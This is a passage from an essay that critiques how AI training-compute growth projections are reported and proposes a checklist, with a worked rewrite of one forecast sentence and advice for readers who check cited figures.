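1. What is counted, and for which models. In January 2025 the writers of the *International AI Safety Report* gave growth of about 4x a year for flagship models, for the average model and for the total compute of notable systems. The total is the average multiplied by the number of models, so both can grow at the same rate only if that number stays constant. In the data that Kumar and Manning used, the total grew 6.3x a year. The interim report compares the average notable model of 2010, at 10^15 FLOP, with the largest of 2023 that had a published figure, at 10^25, and calls this a ten-billion-fold increase. Thirteen years at 4x a year would give only 67 million. Units go wrong too. Sarma and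 colleagues describe training compute in operations per second, which is a speed, and *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on strategic competition, lists the size of training data sets in FLOP.

2. The data window and what it leaves out. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined the public record for 62 selected AI systems. All 35 with downloadable weights had a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed ones had none, including every closed release from 2026. A growth rate "to 2026" may therefore include no recent model from the leading closed developers. Epoch AI sets a good example in its model counts by saying how large a gap might be: well below the frontier, the true number of models could easily be four times its projection.

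3. The shape of the fitted line and the alternatives tried. For the ten largest language models after mid-2020, Epoch AI reports growth of 5.0x a year from a line with a kink. A line with a jump fits equally well (their BIC scores differ by 0.6) and gives 6.7x. After six years the faster line is more than five times higher, but someone who sees only "5x" would not know that it exists.

4. The conditions assumed. *AI Sovereignty* has a sentence saying that data centres of 1 to 5 GW can support training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The figures match Epoch AI's 2024 estimates for 2030, which assumed more efficient chips, 8-bit arithmetic and longer runs. Without those three changes the same power would support roughly 24 times less. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* is clearer about a similar estimate. If the number of chips in the largest machine keeps growing 1.6x a year, it will need about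 2 million in 2030, which would be between 1% and 27% of that year's production, depending on how fast production grows.

5. Whether the author expects the conditions to hold, and with what probability. If authors don't say, people who cite them may fill the gap. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) reports that "industry observers predict" at least three to five more years of exponential growth. It cites a 2024 work by Sevilla and colleagues, apparently Epoch AI's feasibility study, which left the decision to spend the money outside its scope.

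6. What the interval covers. Scharre's 95% band for 2030 excludes Scharre's own projection with cost limits, because the band covers only uncertainty about past growth. Kumar and Manning avoid this confusion by explaining that their intervals reflect uncertainty about the settings of their method but not about models missing from the database.

7. The date after which the author would not rely on the line. OpenAI gave none. A forum post from 2021, *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, argued that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. A year later Lohn and Musser still described the trend as continuing more or less uninterrupted. A note from OpenAI telling readers to refit the line before using it after 2019 might have prompted someone to look sooner.

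8. How and when someone will check the claim. Depending on which 2023 model is the baseline, the interim report's claim about the end of 2026 has either come true already or still needs a run 1.6 or 4 times larger than the largest known one. The writers could have settled this in 2024 by naming the model and the database they would use.

### Existing reporting standards

Costa's proposal for a minimum "forecast packet" is the closest thing yet to a reporting standard for AI forecasts. Its six items are mainly for forecasts of AI capabilities, so several deal with changes in the tests used to measure them. Costa shows why these changes matter using seven systems tested on both the old and new versions of METR's time-horizon test. A doubling on the old version corresponded to an increase of about 2.3x on the new one, so joining the two sets of scores would distort the trend. Training-compute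 trends have the same problem if some estimates include post-training and others don't.

Epidemic forecasters have a fuller list, the EPIFORGE checklist, which Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021) present in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*. A panel of 46 people, including disease modellers and users of their forecasts, scored draft items from 1 to 10 for importance, and items that averaged at least 8 stayed in. The checklist separates forecasts of what will happen from projections of what would happen under stated conditions. It also says that authors should identify forecasting research in the title or abstract.

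| Item | EPIFORGE | Costa's packet |
|---|---|---|
| What is counted | Yes | Yes |
| Data window and exclusions | Yes | Partly: missing data |
| Shape of the line and alternatives | Mostly: model type, comparison with a simple benchmark | No |
| Conditions assumed | Yes | No |
| Whether the author expects them | Partly: a label, but no probability | No |
| What the interval covers | Yes | Partly |
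| Date after which not to rely on it | Mostly: a justified horizon | No |
| How and when to check | Partly: tests on past data | Partly: tests on past data, fixed in advance |

EPIFORGE could be adapted for AI compute with few changes, but neither list includes an item on how likely authors think their conditions are. This omission matters more for a figure that depends on five more years of investment than for a forecast of flu cases two weeks ahead.

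Checklists can improve reporting if someone enforces them. Pollett and colleagues note that many medical journals require them for other kinds of study, and that reporting has improved as a result. Reviewers can use them to grade work after publication. *A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates* used to map the risk of mosquito-borne diseases turned EPIFORGE into nine criteria, each worth 0 to 2 points. Scored the same way on the eight items above, the interim report's sentence about 2026 would get roughly 3 points out of 16, one each for naming a group of models, stating a condition and giving a date.

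### One sentence rewritten

That sentence says that if recent trends continue, developers will train some models by the end of 2026 with 40x to 100x the compute of the largest published in 2023. Using figures that Epoch AI published in the same month, May 2024, the writers could have written it as an extrapolation:

Among models that ranked in the top ten for training compute when released, compute grew 4.2x a year from 2018 to May 2024. This rate comes from fitting a line with one change of slope and excludes two AlphaGo systems; including them lowers it to 3.3x. If growth continues at 4.2x a year from Gemini Ultra (about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, December 2023), the largest model of December 2026 will use about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP, or 74 times as much. The 90% interval for past growth, 3.6x to 4.9x a year, gives a range of 47 to 118 times as much. That range assumes the trend does not change, and we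 take no view on whether it will.

To turn this into a forecast, the writers would also have to allow for ordinary variation from year to year and for the chance that the trend breaks. Farmer and Lafond's formula can supply the first. With yearly shocks of 0.3 orders of magnitude, six years of past data and three years to forecast, the standard deviation is

0.3 × √(3 + 3²/6) ≈ 0.64 orders of magnitude

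With 74x as the central value, the chance of reaching at least 40x is 66%. The chance of a break is a matter of judgement. Suppose the writers had seen a 25% chance that shortages of money, chips or power would hold growth to 2x a year. The central value would then be 8x, with a 14% chance of reaching 40x. The overall chance of reaching 40x is

0.75 × 66% + 0.25 × 14% ≈ 53%

The forecast could then read:

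> We expect the largest model trained by 31 December 2026 to use about 46 times as much compute as Gemini Ultra, or 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP, with an 80% chance that the multiple is between 4 and 380. We think there is a 75% chance that growth stays near 4.2x a year and a 25% chance that shortages cut it to 2x a year. These figures are not meant to be extended beyond 2026. In December 2027 we will compare them with Epoch AI's database, counting both pre-training and post-training compute, and we will say so if the newest models have no estimates.

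The 25% is an example and the yearly shocks are a rough guess, so different writers would get different numbers. Writers who knew how many chips the leading companies had ordered could probably give a narrower range. A reader could easily take "40x to 100x" as the likely range of outcomes, but under this forecast the chance of landing inside it is only about 21%. Grok 4, at 10 times Gemini Ultra's compute, is well below the forecast's central figure but inside its 80% range.

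### What to do with a bare sentence and a citation

Readers seldom get a statement that complete, but they can still learn a good deal from a sentence and its citation, as the passage in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* shows.

1. Find the claim in the cited source and look at the verb. "Predict" in the policy paper seems to go back to "feasible" in Epoch AI's study. A reader should therefore take it as a claim about what developers could do, whatever the policy paper calls it.

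2. Check that the number still describes the same thing. Kumar and Manning took growth of 3.4x a year from Dean and used it for all AI compute. But Dean's figure includes growth in the leading company's share of the world's chips, which they took to be the share in use for AI, so 3.4x describes one company. With 2.25x for the whole world, their weighting would have given 3.3x instead of 4.1x. That is below the lowest rate they tested, which already cut their median count of models above 10^26 FLOP in 2028 from 81 to 64.

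3. Redo the arithmetic. The policy paper says that if current trends continue, a training run may cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. It also says that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that spending has roughly tripled each year. Six years of tripling turns $100 million into $73 billion and $900 million into $656 billion. Reaching a trillion would take faster growth or a higher starting point.

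4. Look for later data, and check which models they include. The largest known run in Epoch AI's data, for example, is a good test of claims about 2025 but a poor one for claims about 2026.

5. Try the decision again with slower growth, such as 2x a year. If the decision stays the same, the bare sentence is good enough. If it changes, the reader needs a forecast, and should either find one or write down their own odds and be clear that they are theirs.

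If the cited source doesn't contain the claim at all, the reader should leave the number out.

### Objections

**Full statements are too long for policy texts, but most of the detail can go in a note.** The two rewritten versions each run to about 100 words, compared with 30 for the original. The main text can keep the two facts that readers are most likely to get wrong: "If training compute keeps growing 4.2x a year, the largest model of December 2026 will use 74 times Gemini Ultra's compute; we give even 40 times only a 53% chance." That is about as long as the original. The note can be short too. Epoch AI took two short paragraphs to explain how one of its estimates changed with the number of models and the starting year. Length is a bigger problem for laws, which have to set a number and can't discuss it in detail, but legislators can put the reasoning in the documents that accompany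 a bill.

Authors often have no considered forecast, and "we take no view" is then a good answer to the fifth item. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to prepare for a range of plausible and consequential scenarios rather than debate precise probabilities. They also want planners to name in advance the events that would make them reassess, which partly serves the purpose of an expiry date. But deciding how many evaluators to hire involves a forecast, even if nobody writes it down. A large panel doesn't have to agree on one. Each of the interim report's 75 contributors could have given a probability that the trend would last until 2026, and the report could have included the median and spread in one sentence.

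**A published baseline implies belief anyway.** If an author publishes a single path and tells others to plan on it, readers will reasonably assume that the author believes it, despite a disclaimer on another page. Keyfitz made much the same point about official demographers, and it is the best argument against relying on labels. Epoch AI accepts this in *AI in 2030*, arguing that its predictions should be "the baseline forecast". But a baseline doesn't show how likely the author thinks it is, since someone who gives a path a 40% chance and someone who gives it a 90% chance might both publish it as one. Some baselines don't imply belief at all. Scharre published one path with cost limits and one without, and the charts don't show which one Scharre thought more likely. Authors who do believe their baseline lose little by stating how likely they think it is.
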